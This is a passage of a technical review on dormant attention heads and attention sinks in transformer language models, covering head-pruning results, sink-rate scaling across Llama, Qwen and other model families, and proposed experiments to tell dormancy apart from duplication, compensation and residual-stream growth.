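Steps 3 and 4 are the hardest, because someone has to read a list of tokens and guess what they have in common. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, offer a way to make the list more informative. They average a head's attention over a large body of text for each pair of vocabulary items and use the averages to predict the head's output in a given context. They then measure how far the actual output departs from the prediction, which makes a head's rare activity stand out at words where it is usually dormant.

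In a ranking of heads by this deviation, those that earlier work had linked to learning from examples in the prompt clustered near the top. Other high-ranking heads tracked position or content. The method needs no task and no ablation, so it suits a first pass over every head in a model.

Sorting tokens by how far the head's output deviates from its average for that token could miss the apostrophe head. The token "m" probably follows an apostrophe most of the time, so its average would already include the head's active output and the deviation would be small. Sorting by raw output norm would find this head, so it makes sense to use both lists.

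### Evidence that the same heads stay quiet

The best evidence for permanent dormancy comes from Fu and colleagues, who trained models with 2 billion parameters and measured each head's mean implicit gate on several datasets. Within a layer, a few heads had most of the activity, and they were largely the same on every dataset. Fu and colleagues also cite DuoAttention, an earlier method based on the finding that a model's important heads stay the same across datasets.

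They then trained a version with a penalty for uneven gates within a layer. Activity spread over more heads, and different datasets activated different ones. With standard attention, the average score over ten benchmarks rose from 45.46 to 46.83. This suggests that some heads in the ordinary model were idle because of how training went, and could have learned to do something useful. These results would be hard to explain if every quiet head were already important on some rare input.

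But a low mean gate doesn't rule out rare use. If a head's gate is at 0.05 on most tokens and fully open on 1 in 200, its mean is 0.055, a difference nobody would notice on a heat map. The models may also be unusual. Fu and colleagues trained them on about 40 billion tokens of educational web pages (20 tokens per parameter). By Guo and colleagues' estimate, Llama 2 may have had up to 160 billion tokens of code alone, so it had far more opportunity to develop a head like layer 16 head 25.

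Fu and colleagues also interpret the zeroing experiments of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues as showing that dormant heads contribute little to any task, but in those experiments the heads to zero were chosen separately for each input.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' comparison of three datasets on OLMo-2 is more relevant because it also shows which layers the selected heads were in. Selecting heads by normalised output norm gave a similar share in each layer on MMLU, PIQA and WinoGrande. The shares were very different when heads were selected by sink score, which gave mostly heads in later layers on MMLU but included over half of those in layer 3 on PIQA.

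The stability of the output norm is encouraging for the score, but it concerns layers, not individual heads. If the score identifies 5 of a layer's 32 heads as inactive on each of two datasets, they could be the same 5 heads or 10 different ones. The researchers found that the set of inactive heads changed as three web texts grew longer, and concluded that inactivity depends on context.

A better check is to compare the lists of dormant heads from different datasets. If two lists each contained a random 15% of a model's heads, about 8% of the heads on at least one list would be on both. The overlap should be much larger than that if the same heads are dormant on all kinds of text. Comparing the lists from two halves of one dataset shows how much overlap to expect when the kind of text doesn't change.

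Even if all three benchmarks agreed that a head is dormant, it could still be active on other kinds of input, since all three consist of short English questions with a fixed set of answers. Suppose a head becomes active in only one domain out of ten. Tests on three randomly chosen domains would all miss it 73% of the time, and three benchmarks this similar are closer to one random choice than to three. It would take 29 random choices to bring the chance of missing it below 5%.

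### Wider surveys of heads

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B at 102,400 positions in four novels. Sinks received 60% of the attention, and their share was highest in the early layers. A third of the heads accounted for half of the remaining attention. This implies an average implicit gate of about 0.6 in that third and 0.3 in the others, so closed gates must be much less widespread in this model than the 60% sink share might suggest. Some heads could still be closed throughout the sample. The sample is large enough to catch quite rare triggers, but only those that occur in novels.

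Other heads may become active only on a particular kind of task. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) gave an instruction-tuned Llama-3.2-3B one relevant document among 19 irrelevant ones and measured the share of each head's attention that went to the relevant one. That share was above 10% for only 37 of the 672 heads, and above 20% for only 2. Most of the 37 were in layers 8 to 18. A short multiple-choice question contains no documents to search, so it is a poor test of whether the model needs these heads.

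The paper also found that heads moved attention from the sink to the documents when the context was long, and it suggests using sink attention to detect when heads become active. This is a reasonable first filter, but longer text alone also lowers sink attention. Comparing the long context with an equally long one that has no relevant document would show how much of the change is due to length.

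## Working out how much of a model's prunability dormancy explains

Sok and colleagues provide the best evidence that sink attention can be used to choose a fixed list of heads to prune. They removed heads one at a time, then permanently removed groups of heads with high sink scores.

### Removing high-sink heads, alone and in groups

Removing a single high-sink head barely changed MMLU accuracy in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, except for some heads in Llama's early layers. Removing low-sink heads had more varied effects, especially in Gemma.

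But many low-sink heads were just as easy to remove. In Llama and Qwen, most of them could be removed with accuracy staying close to the baseline. The same was true of heads in the first few layers of Qwen and Gemma, where sink scores are notably low. Dormancy on the BOS token can't explain why those heads are removable. A high sink score also doesn't guarantee that a head can be removed safely. In the tests by Yoo and colleagues, removing one head with a sink score of 0.88 did harm.

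For the group removals, Sok and colleagues ranked heads by sink score and zeroed the top-ranked heads' parts of the output matrix. They compared this with Mag-SP, which removes the heads with the smallest weights, and Wanda-SP, which multiplies the size of the weights by the size of the activations that they act on. This is the average accuracy on eight multiple-choice tests:

| Model | Pruning ratio | Sink score | Wanda-SP | Mag-SP |
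| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B (intact: 64.8%) | 12.5% | 64.1% | 59.4% | 54.3% |
| | 25% | 62.4% | 46.4% | 46.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (intact: 67.3%) | 12.5% | 66.9% | 64.7% | 51.4% |
| | 25% | 63.1% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen3-4B (intact: 64.9%) | 12.5% | 64.3% | 61.8% | 50.2% |
| | 25% | 60.2% | 56.5% | 41.5% |

The sink score performs best in every comparison. At the lower ratio, no model loses more than 0.7 points, which is impressive for a method that uses only attention. But the margin over Wanda-SP is smaller than the paper's summary suggests. Sok and colleagues say both competing methods lose 10 to 15 points in Gemma and Qwen at 12.5%, but in their table Wanda-SP loses 5.4 and 3.1.

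The comparison also lacks a random baseline. It shows that the sink score beats two other criteria, but not how much better it is than choosing heads at random from the same layers.

Sok and colleagues suggest that removing a single head affects Gemma more because it has only 272 heads, compared with 1,024 in Llama and 1,152 in Qwen, and so has fewer to spare. The results for removing groups of heads don't fit this explanation well. With 25% of heads removed, Gemma loses 2.4 points, while Llama loses 4.2 and Qwen 4.7.

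### What the 12.5% counts

The pruning ratio means different things in different parts of the paper. An appendix describes the 12.5% ratio for removing whole blocks (an attention layer together with its feed-forward layer) as a parameter budget. But in Gemma-3-4B, this ratio removes 4 of 34 blocks, which hold 8.8% of the parameters.

Sok and colleagues don't define the ratio for heads, but their overlap figures suggest what it means. Gemma-3-4B has 8 heads per layer, and the method spares the first and last layers, which leaves 32 layers to prune. At 12.5%, the overlaps between the three methods' lists are 0.2188, 0.1250 and 0.3438, which match 7/32, 4/32 and 11/32 to four decimal places. We would expect these fractions if each method removes one head from each of the 32 layers and the overlap is the share of layers in which two methods pick the same head. Each method would then remove 32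 of the model's 272 heads, or 11.8%.

If this is right, the method removes one head even from a layer where no head attends much to BOS, and only one from a deep layer where seven of the eight heads are dormant. The pruned heads therefore aren't the ones with the highest sink scores in the whole model, and the good results don't test the paper's further claim that sink heads explain why deep layers are easier to prune. Spreading the removals evenly may also have helped accuracy by preventing any layer from losing most of its heads.

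These 32 heads also hold only about 2% of Gemma's parameters, based on the appendix's figure that removing 23 of its 34 attention layers would save 12.5%.

### What the multiple-choice average hides

At the same 12.5% ratio, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 86.1% to 31.7%. Its multiple-choice average fell by 0.6 points.

One possible reason is that GSM8K requires the model to write out a solution, so small errors can compound. If pruning added a 1% chance of a fatal mistake at each of 100 tokens, the model would keep only $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$ of its correct answers, which is about what happened. Another possibility is that some of the removed heads become active in multi-step arithmetic, which would make this a case of apparent redundancy. Measuring the pruned model's loss on each token of correct solutions would help distinguish these explanations, since general damage should raise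 the loss across many tokens, while removing arithmetic heads should raise it most at particular numbers or steps.

Sok and colleagues cite similar losses on generation tasks for Wanda-SP and Mag-SP, so the problem isn't limited to sink scores. But it still undermines their suggestion that sink scores identify the heads that matter for complex inference.

Perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, also gives a less favourable picture:

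| Model | Intact | Sink score, 12.5% | Wanda-SP, 12.5% | Sink score, 25% | Wanda-SP, 25% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 10.21 | 11.27 | 13.53 | 16.03 | 33.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.71 | 11.25 | 8.50 | 20.55 | 10.75 |
| Qwen3-4B | 17.31 | 19.87 | 18.49 | 34.87 | 20.52 |

Wanda-SP does better on Llama and Qwen. At 25%, Llama's average loss per token rises by about 0.98 nats. Removing those heads shouldn't have raised the loss this much if they were writing almost nothing on Wikipedia text.

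The choice of scoring text may explain part of the split. The sink scores came from MMLU questions, and MMLU is also one of the eight tests. The overlap doesn't leak any answers, and leaving MMLU out hardly changes Gemma's result at 12.5% (65.5% to 64.7% on the other seven tests). But all eight tests use short questions with a few possible answers, so a head that is dormant on all of them may still be active on an encyclopedia article.

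### How far the pruning lists overlap

The overlap figures are hard to interpret without the overlap expected by chance. If two methods each pick one of eight heads at random in every layer, they agree in an eighth of the layers on average. For Llama and Qwen, where each method picks 4 of 32 heads per layer, the expected overlap is about 0.075.

| Model, at 12.5% | Expected by chance | Sink score and Wanda-SP | Sink score and Mag-SP |
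| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.125 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.075 | 0.380 | 0.081 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.075 | 0.445 | 0.105 |

So the sink score agrees with Wanda-SP well above chance, but its agreement with weight size is close to chance. This makes sense if Wanda-SP scores heads at the output matrix, where the activations are the heads' outputs, because its score then approximates how much each head adds to the residual stream. Heads with high sink scores tend to add little, but an overlap of 0.38 means the sink-score and Wanda-SP lists share only about 55% of their heads.

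Wanda-SP preserves accuracy less well than the sink score, which is surprising because Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that output norms usually beat sink scores. But they chose heads separately for each input and measured the heads' outputs on the MMLU prompts themselves. If Wanda-SP used general text for calibration, as pruning methods often do, its choice of heads to remove would suit WikiText better than MMLU. Scoring heads on the same prompts for every method would test this explanation.

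An approach that learns which heads to remove together finds far more of them. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, froze each model's weights and trained an on/off gate for every head. The training penalised open gates and any increase in the model's loss on WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia articles. They then tested on a separate part of the same collection:

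| Model | Heads removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | After removing as many random heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 (61%) | 10.08 | 9.16 | 146.82 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 374 of 1,024 (37%) | 6.90 | 6.73 | 17.20 |

The random baseline shows that the choice of which heads to remove matters a great deal. But the removed heads aren't useless. Before pruning, GPT-2-XL could continue 5,590 passages of its training data word for word from their first 16 tokens, and afterwards it could continue only 315. When Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro trained the gates on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, they removed a different set of only 558 heads. The share of heads that can be removed therefore depends on the selection method and the test as well as on the model.

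Their entropy measurements give a hint about how many of the 729 heads were dormant. On memorised text, the average entropy of GPT-2-XL's attention rose from 1.27 per head before pruning to 3.53 afterwards. This could be because the remaining heads began to attend more broadly, as they suggest, or because the gates removed low-entropy heads. They rule out the second explanation because entropy played no part in training the gates, but that doesn't follow, since dormant heads have low entropy and should be among the least harmful to remove whatever the training objective.

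The original 1,200 heads had a total entropy of 1,528. If the 729 removed heads contributed almost none of it, the other 471 already averaged about 3.24 before pruning, and pruning raised this by only 0.29. So the gates may well have removed mostly dormant heads. They may also have removed heads that focus on one useful token, since these have low entropy too. The sink weights of the 729 heads would show how many of them were dormant.

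### The accounting for Llama-3.1-8B

Enough published figures exist for Llama-3.1-8B to attempt a rough account of its 1,024 heads:

| Heads in Llama-3.1-8B | Share | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sink score above 0.8 | 46% | about 471 |
| Zeroed together by sink score, within 1% of MMLU accuracy | 8.6% | about 88 |
| Zeroed together by output norm, within 1% of MMLU accuracy | 17.1% | about 175 |

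The 46% comes from Barbero and colleagues, and the other two figures come from Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. If we take these figures at face value, the number of removable heads the sink score could identify is only about a fifth of the number of high-sink heads. Even if all 175 heads in the last row were dormant, they would be only 37% of the 471 high-sink heads. High sink attention would then be far from enough to make a head removable along with the others.

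But the 46% and the 8.6% come from different prompts. The MMLU prompts were long, which lowers sink scores. If only 10% of heads scored above 0.8 on those prompts, 8.6% would mean nearly all of the strongly dormant heads could be removed. Counting the heads that score above 0.8 on the same MMLU prompts would show which reading is more accurate.

The removable share can also differ from the share of heads that are harmless to remove, because it measures how far down a ranking the researcher can go before accuracy drops by 1%. If the 89th head on the list is essential, the count stops at 88, even if the next 300 are useless. The harmful removals in Llama's early layers suggest this could well have happened.

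Sok and colleagues' results from removing heads in groups were broadly similar. If their ratio works as the overlap figures suggest, the 12.5% setting permanently removed about 120 of Llama's heads and lowered MMLU accuracy by 1.9 points, while the 25% setting removed about 240 and lowered it by 12.9 points. If the model needed none of its 471 high-sink heads, removing 240 of them should not lower accuracy. But the method removes an equal number of heads from each layer, so some of the 240 may not have had high sink scores.

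Comparing the 8.6% with the 17.1% is safer, since both come from the same prompts and the same margin. On an average input, at least half of the removable heads found by output norm are not among those found by sink score. Those heads might attend to a sink but rank lower by sink score, or their outputs might be small for another reason.

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also used each score to select about a tenth of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B on educational web pages. Fewer than 19% of the heads with the smallest average outputs were also among those with the highest sink scores. This small overlap does not necessarily favour the other reasons. If nearly half the model's heads have sink scores above 0.8, the top tenth leaves out most of them, and a head scoring 0.9 could be thoroughly dormant without being selected.

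The missing quantity is the share of removable heads that are dormant, compared with the share of all heads that are:

$$\frac{\text{dormant and removable heads}}{\text{removable heads}} \quad\text{against}\quad \frac{\text{dormant heads}}{\text{all heads}}$$

If 46% of all heads are dormant, a random set of 175 heads would contain about 80 dormant ones. Finding 80 dormant heads among the 175 removable ones would therefore be no evidence that dormancy makes heads removable, but finding 160 would be strong evidence. The published figures don't include how many of the removable heads are dormant, so we can't use them to work out what fraction of Llama's prunability is due to dormancy.

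### Deep layers and the growing residual stream

Heads in deep layers could be easy to remove even if they are fully active. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the stream's norm tends to grow with depth. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) reports that the stream grows faster than the layers' outputs, which makes it harder for later layers to change its direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that this follows from the additive design, because the stream grows even when each update is at a right angle to it. Later layers could compensate with larger weights, but most training penalises large weights through weight decay.

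If every update has length 1 and is at a right angle to the stream, the stream has length $\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ updates. The next update then turns it by

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If all updates are equally long and at right angles to each other, a new update turns the residual stream by 27 degrees after 4 updates and by 7 degrees after 60, the number in 30 layers with an attention and a feed-forward update each. The later update therefore changes the direction much less, whatever its heads attend to. Dividing output norms by the layer average hides this, because it compares heads only with others in the same layer.

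A layer can be useful even if it only slightly changes the direction of the residual stream. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) points out that small relative updates make the states before and after a layer look alike regardless of what the layer computes. Pruning methods that remove the layers whose inputs and outputs are most similar may therefore mistake small changes for unimportant ones.

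The choice of test matters here too. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, removed 8 of the 32 layers in an instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and used a linear map, fitted on ordinary text, to approximate what the missing layers did:

| Layers removed | MMLU accuracy | WikiText-2 perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.4% | 13.7 |
| 8 deep layers | 67.1% | 39.4 |
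| 8 layers chosen to keep perplexity low | 27.0% | 22.6 |

Removing the deep layers barely changes MMLU accuracy but nearly triples perplexity. Removing the layers chosen to keep perplexity low cuts MMLU accuracy almost to the 25% expected from guessing, because they include middle layers that MMLU depends on.

Sok and colleagues argue that deep layers can be pruned because dormant heads are concentrated there. In their single-head experiments, average sink scores are high in deep layers, where removing a head does little harm. But depth itself could produce the same pattern. When whole blocks were removed from Gemma-3-4B, choosing them by average sink score kept average accuracy at 58.9%, compared with 45.6% for a method based on input–output similarity. In Llama, removing blocks from the end did better than using sink scores (42.6% against 39.0%). Blocks also contain feed-forward layers,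 which don't attend to anything, so dormant heads can only partly explain why a whole block is removable.

### Duplicated heads and compensation

Heads may also be removable because other heads duplicate them. *ProxyAttn* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) examined the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on a text of 8,000 tokens. They took the 1,024 tokens that one head attended to most and measured how much of another head's attention went to the same tokens. Outside the first layer, this share was very high, especially in deeper layers. They could use one averaged head's attention scores to decide which parts of the text all 32 heads in a layer should attend to, with almost no loss on a set of long-text tests.

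This shows that the heads attend to similar positions, but their outputs can still differ, because each head has its own part of the output matrix and may have its own value vectors. Sinks could also produce much of the overlap. If two heads each put 70% of their attention on the first token, they overlap by at least 70%, even if the rest of their attention goes to different tokens. A better test of duplication would exclude the sinks and compare the vectors that the heads write.

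The evidence for duplication is more direct for whole layers. In four model families, Su and colleagues found that removing two nearby groups of layers together usually does more damage than the two separate removals combined, if neither group is critical by itself. Duplication would have this effect. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the extra damage was larger when the two groups made more similar updates, even after accounting for the distance between them. This relationship was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma-3-4B, so duplication may not be the general explanation.

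Compensation is a third possibility, and normalisation alone can produce some of it. If a head's output makes the residual stream longer, removing the head causes the normalisation before the model's prediction to magnify the rest of the stream. Suppose the stream has length 10 without the head, and the head adds a vector of length 5 at a right angle, for a total length of 11.2. Removing the head then magnifies everything else by about 12%. If the head is dormant and writes a vector of length 0.05, removing it magnifies everything else by about 0.001%.

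*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* found this effect in Pythia-160M, using a head in the last attention layer, after which only normalisation could compensate. In the larger models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they examined, so other components must account for most of it. In either case, removing a head that writes almost nothing leaves little to compensate for.

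### An experiment that could separate the explanations

These explanations make different predictions about the heads that seem removable:

| Explanation | What the heads write | Cost of removing many together |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dormancy | Almost nothing, with most attention on a sink | Almost nothing |
| Long residual stream | Ordinary outputs for their layer | Small for each head, but it adds up |
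| Duplication | Sizeable outputs that resemble other heads' outputs | Much more than the sum of single removals |
| Compensation | Sizeable outputs | Small, until the compensating components are gone too |

A good test would start with a set of removable heads chosen without sink scores, for example by learned gates. On the same prompts, the researcher would measure each head's total attention weight on sink tokens and the ratio of its output norm, taken after the output matrix, to the norm of the residual stream. These measurements would show how much the removable and dormant heads overlap, which is the missing figure.

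The next step would be to compare matched groups of heads from the same layers:

1. Match heads by output norm but not by sink weight. If low-sink heads are as cheap to remove as high-sink ones, small outputs explain the result and a sink is only one way to produce them.
2. Match heads by sink weight but not by output norm. If the ones with larger outputs cost more to remove, sink attention alone is not the reason that heads are removable.
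3. Remove active heads with ordinary outputs from early and deep layers. If they are much cheaper to remove in deep layers, the long residual stream is probably part of the explanation.
4. Remove growing groups of each kind and compare the damage with the sum of single removals. If it is much larger, check whether other heads' outputs changed. Compensating heads should write something different after the removal, while duplicates can go on writing the same thing.

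Each group needs several random draws and should be evaluated with tests that weren't used to choose the heads, including generated solutions, code and perplexity on ordinary text.

Researchers could test the causal claim more directly by training two models that differ only in how easily they can form sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* found no sinks in small models after replacing softmax with ReLU, even with four layers of four heads. If a larger ReLU model had just as many removable heads as its softmax counterpart, sinks wouldn't be necessary for prunability. But a ReLU head can still output nothing, so researchers would also have to measure outputs. If the removable heads had near-zero outputs, they were switched off in some other way, while sizeable outputs would point to duplication, compensation or the long residual stream.

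## Comparing dormancy across model sizes

If dormancy makes heads removable and larger models have a larger share of dormant heads, then a larger share of their heads should be removable. The over-mixing account predicts that dormancy grows with model size, because deeper models would need stronger sinks. Sink rates do rise with size in some model families. The share of removable heads does not rise steadily, but measurements of it stop at models with 14 billion parameters.

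### Sink rates in Llama 3.1

The clearest growth is in Llama 3.1, which Meta released in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. Barbero and colleagues ran the three models on 170 prompts and measured the share of heads with a sink score above 0.8. The last three columns convert these shares to numbers of heads:

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | All heads | Sink rate | Heads above 0.8 | Other heads | Other heads per layer |
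| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 32 | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97% | 471 | 553 | 17 |
| 70B | 80 | 64 | 5,120 | 73.49% | 3,763 | 1,357 | 17 |
| 405B | 126 | 128 | 16,128 | 78.29% | 12,627 | 3,501 | 28 |

The number of heads below the threshold rises more than sixfold from 8B to 405B, so the larger model uses more heads. Their percentage falls because the number above the threshold rises 27-fold. These counts are averages over the prompts, so the heads above the threshold may differ from prompt to prompt.

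The 70B model has twice as many heads per layer as the 8B model, but both have about 17 per layer below the threshold, as if all the added heads had strong sinks. The 405B model doesn't fit this pattern. It has 64 more heads per layer than the 70B model, and about 11 more fall below the threshold. With only three models, the match between the 8B and 70B models could easily be a coincidence.

If it isn't, it only partly supports the over-mixing account. The extra sinks in the 70B model offset its extra heads in each layer, but not its extra layers, and the bound on mixing multiplies across layers. But a head with a sink score of 0.99 counts the same as one with 0.81, so average attention to the sink could have risen more than the counts suggest.

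The sink rate rises by 27.5 percentage points between 8B and 70B, but by only 4.8 between 70B and 405B. Extrapolating linearly from the first increase to even larger models would therefore be a mistake.

The growth also depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.3, Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 99% for LLaMA3-8B. A larger model in the same family could hardly have a higher rate, so the growth in this family is in the strength of the sinks.

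A modest increase in strength can produce a large jump in the sink rate. A head's sink weight rises from 0.7 to 0.8 when the sink's logit increases by only about 0.54 relative to the other tokens' logits. If many heads in the 8B model score just under 0.8, a shift of that size would move them all across the threshold, although their implicit gates would only fall from 0.3 to 0.2.

### Other model families

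Gu and colleagues compared model sizes within the GPT-2, OPT, Pythia and Llama families, using a threshold of 0.3. In the main text, they report that larger models tend to have more obvious sinks only in the Pythia family. But in an appendix, where they plot the same measure against accuracy on a sentence-completion test, they report that sinks grow with model size within each family.

The figures for Llama 2 fit the main text better. The sink rate is 92.5% at 7B and 91.7% at 13B, and 92.9% and 90.9% in the chat versions. But these rates are too close to the maximum to show much about whether the rate grows with model size. Size also predicts sink strength poorly across families, since OPT models have stronger sinks than Pythia models of similar size.

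Among the models that Gu and colleagues trained themselves, however, the sink rate was 18.2% in one with about 60 million parameters (not counting the embeddings) and 45.1% in one with a billion. Some of this difference could come from training, because the amount of data and the learning rate both affect sink rates.

Fu and colleagues conclude that larger models have more uneven gates and use a smaller share of their heads. They ran GPT-OSS (20B and 120B), Llama (7B to 70B) and Qwen (0.5B to 72B) models on 500 GSM8K maths problems each, averaged each head's implicit gate over all tokens, and plotted the averages as a heatmap with one cell per head.

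This conclusion comes from looking at the heatmaps, without a number for each model size. Heatmaps can mislead here because Llama-2-70B has five times as many heads as Llama-2-7B, so the same proportion of inactive heads produces five times as many dark cells. The Qwen and Llama series also each mix two generations of models. Some of the models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so it isn't obvious how to rank them by size.

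The same paper defines a measure that could have tested the trend: the standard deviation of the gates in a layer divided by their mean, averaged over layers. If half the heads in a layer have a gate of 0.7 and the rest have 0.1, the layer scores 0.75. But a layer in which every gate is at 0.05 scores zero, although all its heads are nearly closed. The mean gate and the number of heads below a fixed cut-off would measure dormancy better.

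Fu and colleagues' penalty for uneven gates provides some indirect evidence. If larger models waste more of their heads, they should gain more from the penalty. In models trained from scratch with standard attention, it raised the average benchmark score by 1.28 points at 0.6B, 0.76 at 1B and 1.37 at 2B, so the gain didn't increase steadily with size.

Among existing models fine-tuned with the penalty, the larger one did gain more. The penalty raised Qwen3-4B's average by 0.5 points on reasoning tests and 1.3 on long-text tests, and Qwen3-8B's by 1.7 and 4.7. But with ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B had scored slightly lower than Qwen3-4B on both sets, which is odd for the larger model. Part of its gain may therefore have come from limiting damage done by the fine-tuning.

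### Removable shares in Qwen2.5

Sandoval-Segura and colleagues tested five sizes of Qwen2.5, which makes this the best available series for removable heads. For each model and test, the table gives the removable share with whichever of the 12 scores worked best:

| Model | Heads | MMLU | PIQA | WinoGrande |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 336 | 14.4% | 18.4% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 336 | 7.6% | 24.3% | 12.7% |
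| Qwen2.5-3B | 576 | 8.8% | 21.4% | 10.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 784 | 7.5% | 28.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1,920 | 11.0% | 26.1% | 10.8% |

The smallest model has the largest removable share of heads on MMLU and the smallest on PIQA. Someone who used only MMLU might conclude that pruning gets harder as models grow, and PIQA alone might lead them to the opposite conclusion. WinoGrande shows no clear trend. Because the order of the sizes depends on the test, the series doesn't support a claim that the removable share rises or falls with model size.

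The 1% margin is also more lenient for small models if they score closer to chance, which could inflate their removable share. Suppose that a small model answers 45% of four-choice questions correctly and a large one answers 80%. Guessing would give 25%, so a loss of one percentage point is 5% of the small model's lead over guessing but only 1.8% of the large model's.

Using the sink score alone makes the series harder to interpret. On MMLU, the share of heads removable by this score rises from 1.3% at 7B to 11.0% at 14B. The score misses most of the sink attention in the 7B model, whose sink is usually the second token rather than the first, as in Qwen2.5-14B, so the increase is not clear evidence of an effect of scale.

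Sandoval-Segura and colleagues also compared each model's distribution of head scores using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one distribution would have to move to match another. The distributions were very similar on most scores for models from 0.5B to 7B. Qwen2.5-14B differed from the smaller models on every score except the average length of the value vectors and its layer-normalised version.

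On the sink score, Qwen2.5-14B looked more like the Llama models than the other Qwen2.5 models, probably because its sink is the first token, as in Llama-3.1-8B. The sink's position doesn't explain the differences in attention entropy and output norm, which don't depend on where the sink is. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that larger models may specialise their heads differently. That is possible, but the evidence comes from a single model, and they note that the number of training tokens for each size isn't public.

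In the Llama models, the removable share doesn't clearly grow with size. On MMLU, it was 8.3% for Llama-3.2-3B and 17.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, but the order reversed in the instruction-tuned versions, with 13.0% for the 3B model and 11.0% for the 8B. Meta also made the 3B model by pruning the 8B model and then training it to imitate larger ones, so the pruning may already have removed expendable parts.

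### Why the two measures can disagree

Barbero and colleagues measured the sink rate in models of up to 405B parameters but didn't remove any heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did remove heads, but only from models of up to 14B. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in both studies, so a steep rise in the sink rate above 8B would be compatible with a roughly flat removable share below 14B.

A simple calculation shows how large an effect to look for. Let $D$ be the share of heads with a strong sink, $r_D$ the fraction of those heads that are removable, and $r_A$ the fraction of the other heads that are removable. The removable share is then

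$$R = D\,r_D + (1-D)\,r_A$$

Suppose that $r_D$ is 0.3 and $r_A$ is 0.05 at every size. These values are invented, but they put the 8B model close to its measured share of 17.1%. With the sink rates from Llama 3.1, the formula gives:

| Model | Sink rate | Predicted removable share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8B | 46.0% | 16.5% |
| 70B | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| 405B | 78.3% | 24.6% |

So even if dormancy makes heads removable, the expected rise from 8B to 70B is only about 7 percentage points. Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B differ by that much on MMLU, in the opposite direction, so a single benchmark could easily hide the effect or produce a false one.

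There is also no reason to assume that $r_D$ stays the same. Removing 10% of heads means removing about 100 from the 8B model and 1,600 from the 405B model. If each removal causes an equally small error, the combined error in the larger model is between four times as long, if the errors point in unrelated directions, and 16 times as long, if they all point in the same direction. A longer residual stream would offset some of this increase, and a larger model may also have more heads that can compensate. It isn't clear whether these effects would outweigh the larger error.

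### What else changes with size

Larger models usually have more layers and more heads per layer, and sometimes larger heads. To separate these, Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama-style models with different attention settings. The first two rows below change only the number of heads from the standard 32. The others keep the number of heads times their dimension constant:

| Head dimension | Heads per layer | Share with a strong sink | Strong-sink heads per layer | Other heads per layer | Perplexity |
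| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 8 | 37.1% | 3 | 5 | 10.4 |
| 128 | 16 | 41.7% | 7 | 9 | 10.3 |
| 8 | 512 | 11.0% | 56 | 456 | 10.7 |
| 16 | 256 | 30.8% | 79 | 177 | 10.4 |
| 32 | 128 | 41.1% | 53 | 75 | 10.3 |
| 64 | 64 | 44.1% | 28 | 36 | 10.2 |
| 128 | 32 | 46.0% | 15 | 17 | 10.1 |
| 256 | 16 | 52.1% | 8 | 8 | 10.1 |

Going from 8 to 32 heads of the same dimension adds 24 heads per layer, and about half of them have strong sinks. In Llama 3.1, nearly all the heads that the 70B model adds to each layer have them. The comparison is rough because Sun and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 rather than 0.8, but it suggests that adding heads doesn't by itself produce only dormant ones.

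Gu and colleagues found no consistent effect of head count in their 60-million-parameter models. With 8, 4, 2 and 1 heads per layer, the sink rates were 18.2%, 10.7%, 13.0% and 19.5%. The model with one head per layer has only ten heads, so a single head can shift its sink rate by ten percentage points.

Sun and colleagues identify head dimension as the main architectural influence on sinks. With the number of heads held at 32 per layer, the largest increase came between 16 and 32 dimensions, where the share of heads with a strong sink rose from 9.8% to 27.9%. Head dimension can't explain the growth in Llama 3.1, because its heads have 128 dimensions at every model size.

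Head dimension might explain the growth in Pythia, however. Heads have 32 dimensions in the smallest Pythia models and 128 in the largest, whereas all four sizes of GPT-2 use 64. OPT goes from 64 to 128, but the share in Sun and colleagues' models rose by only 8 points over that range. If head dimension is what matters, the increase in sinks with model size should be clearest in Pythia, and Gu and colleagues report such an increase in their main text.

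**Shared keys and values.** In Llama 3.1, groups of heads share keys and values to save memory. Each layer has eight groups at every model size, so a group has 4 heads in the 8B model, 8 in the 70B and 16 in the 405B. Heads in a group have different queries and different parts of the output matrix, but identical value vectors. Some of the extra heads in the larger models may be dormant because sharing values leaves them less to add, which would be an effect of this design rather than of size.

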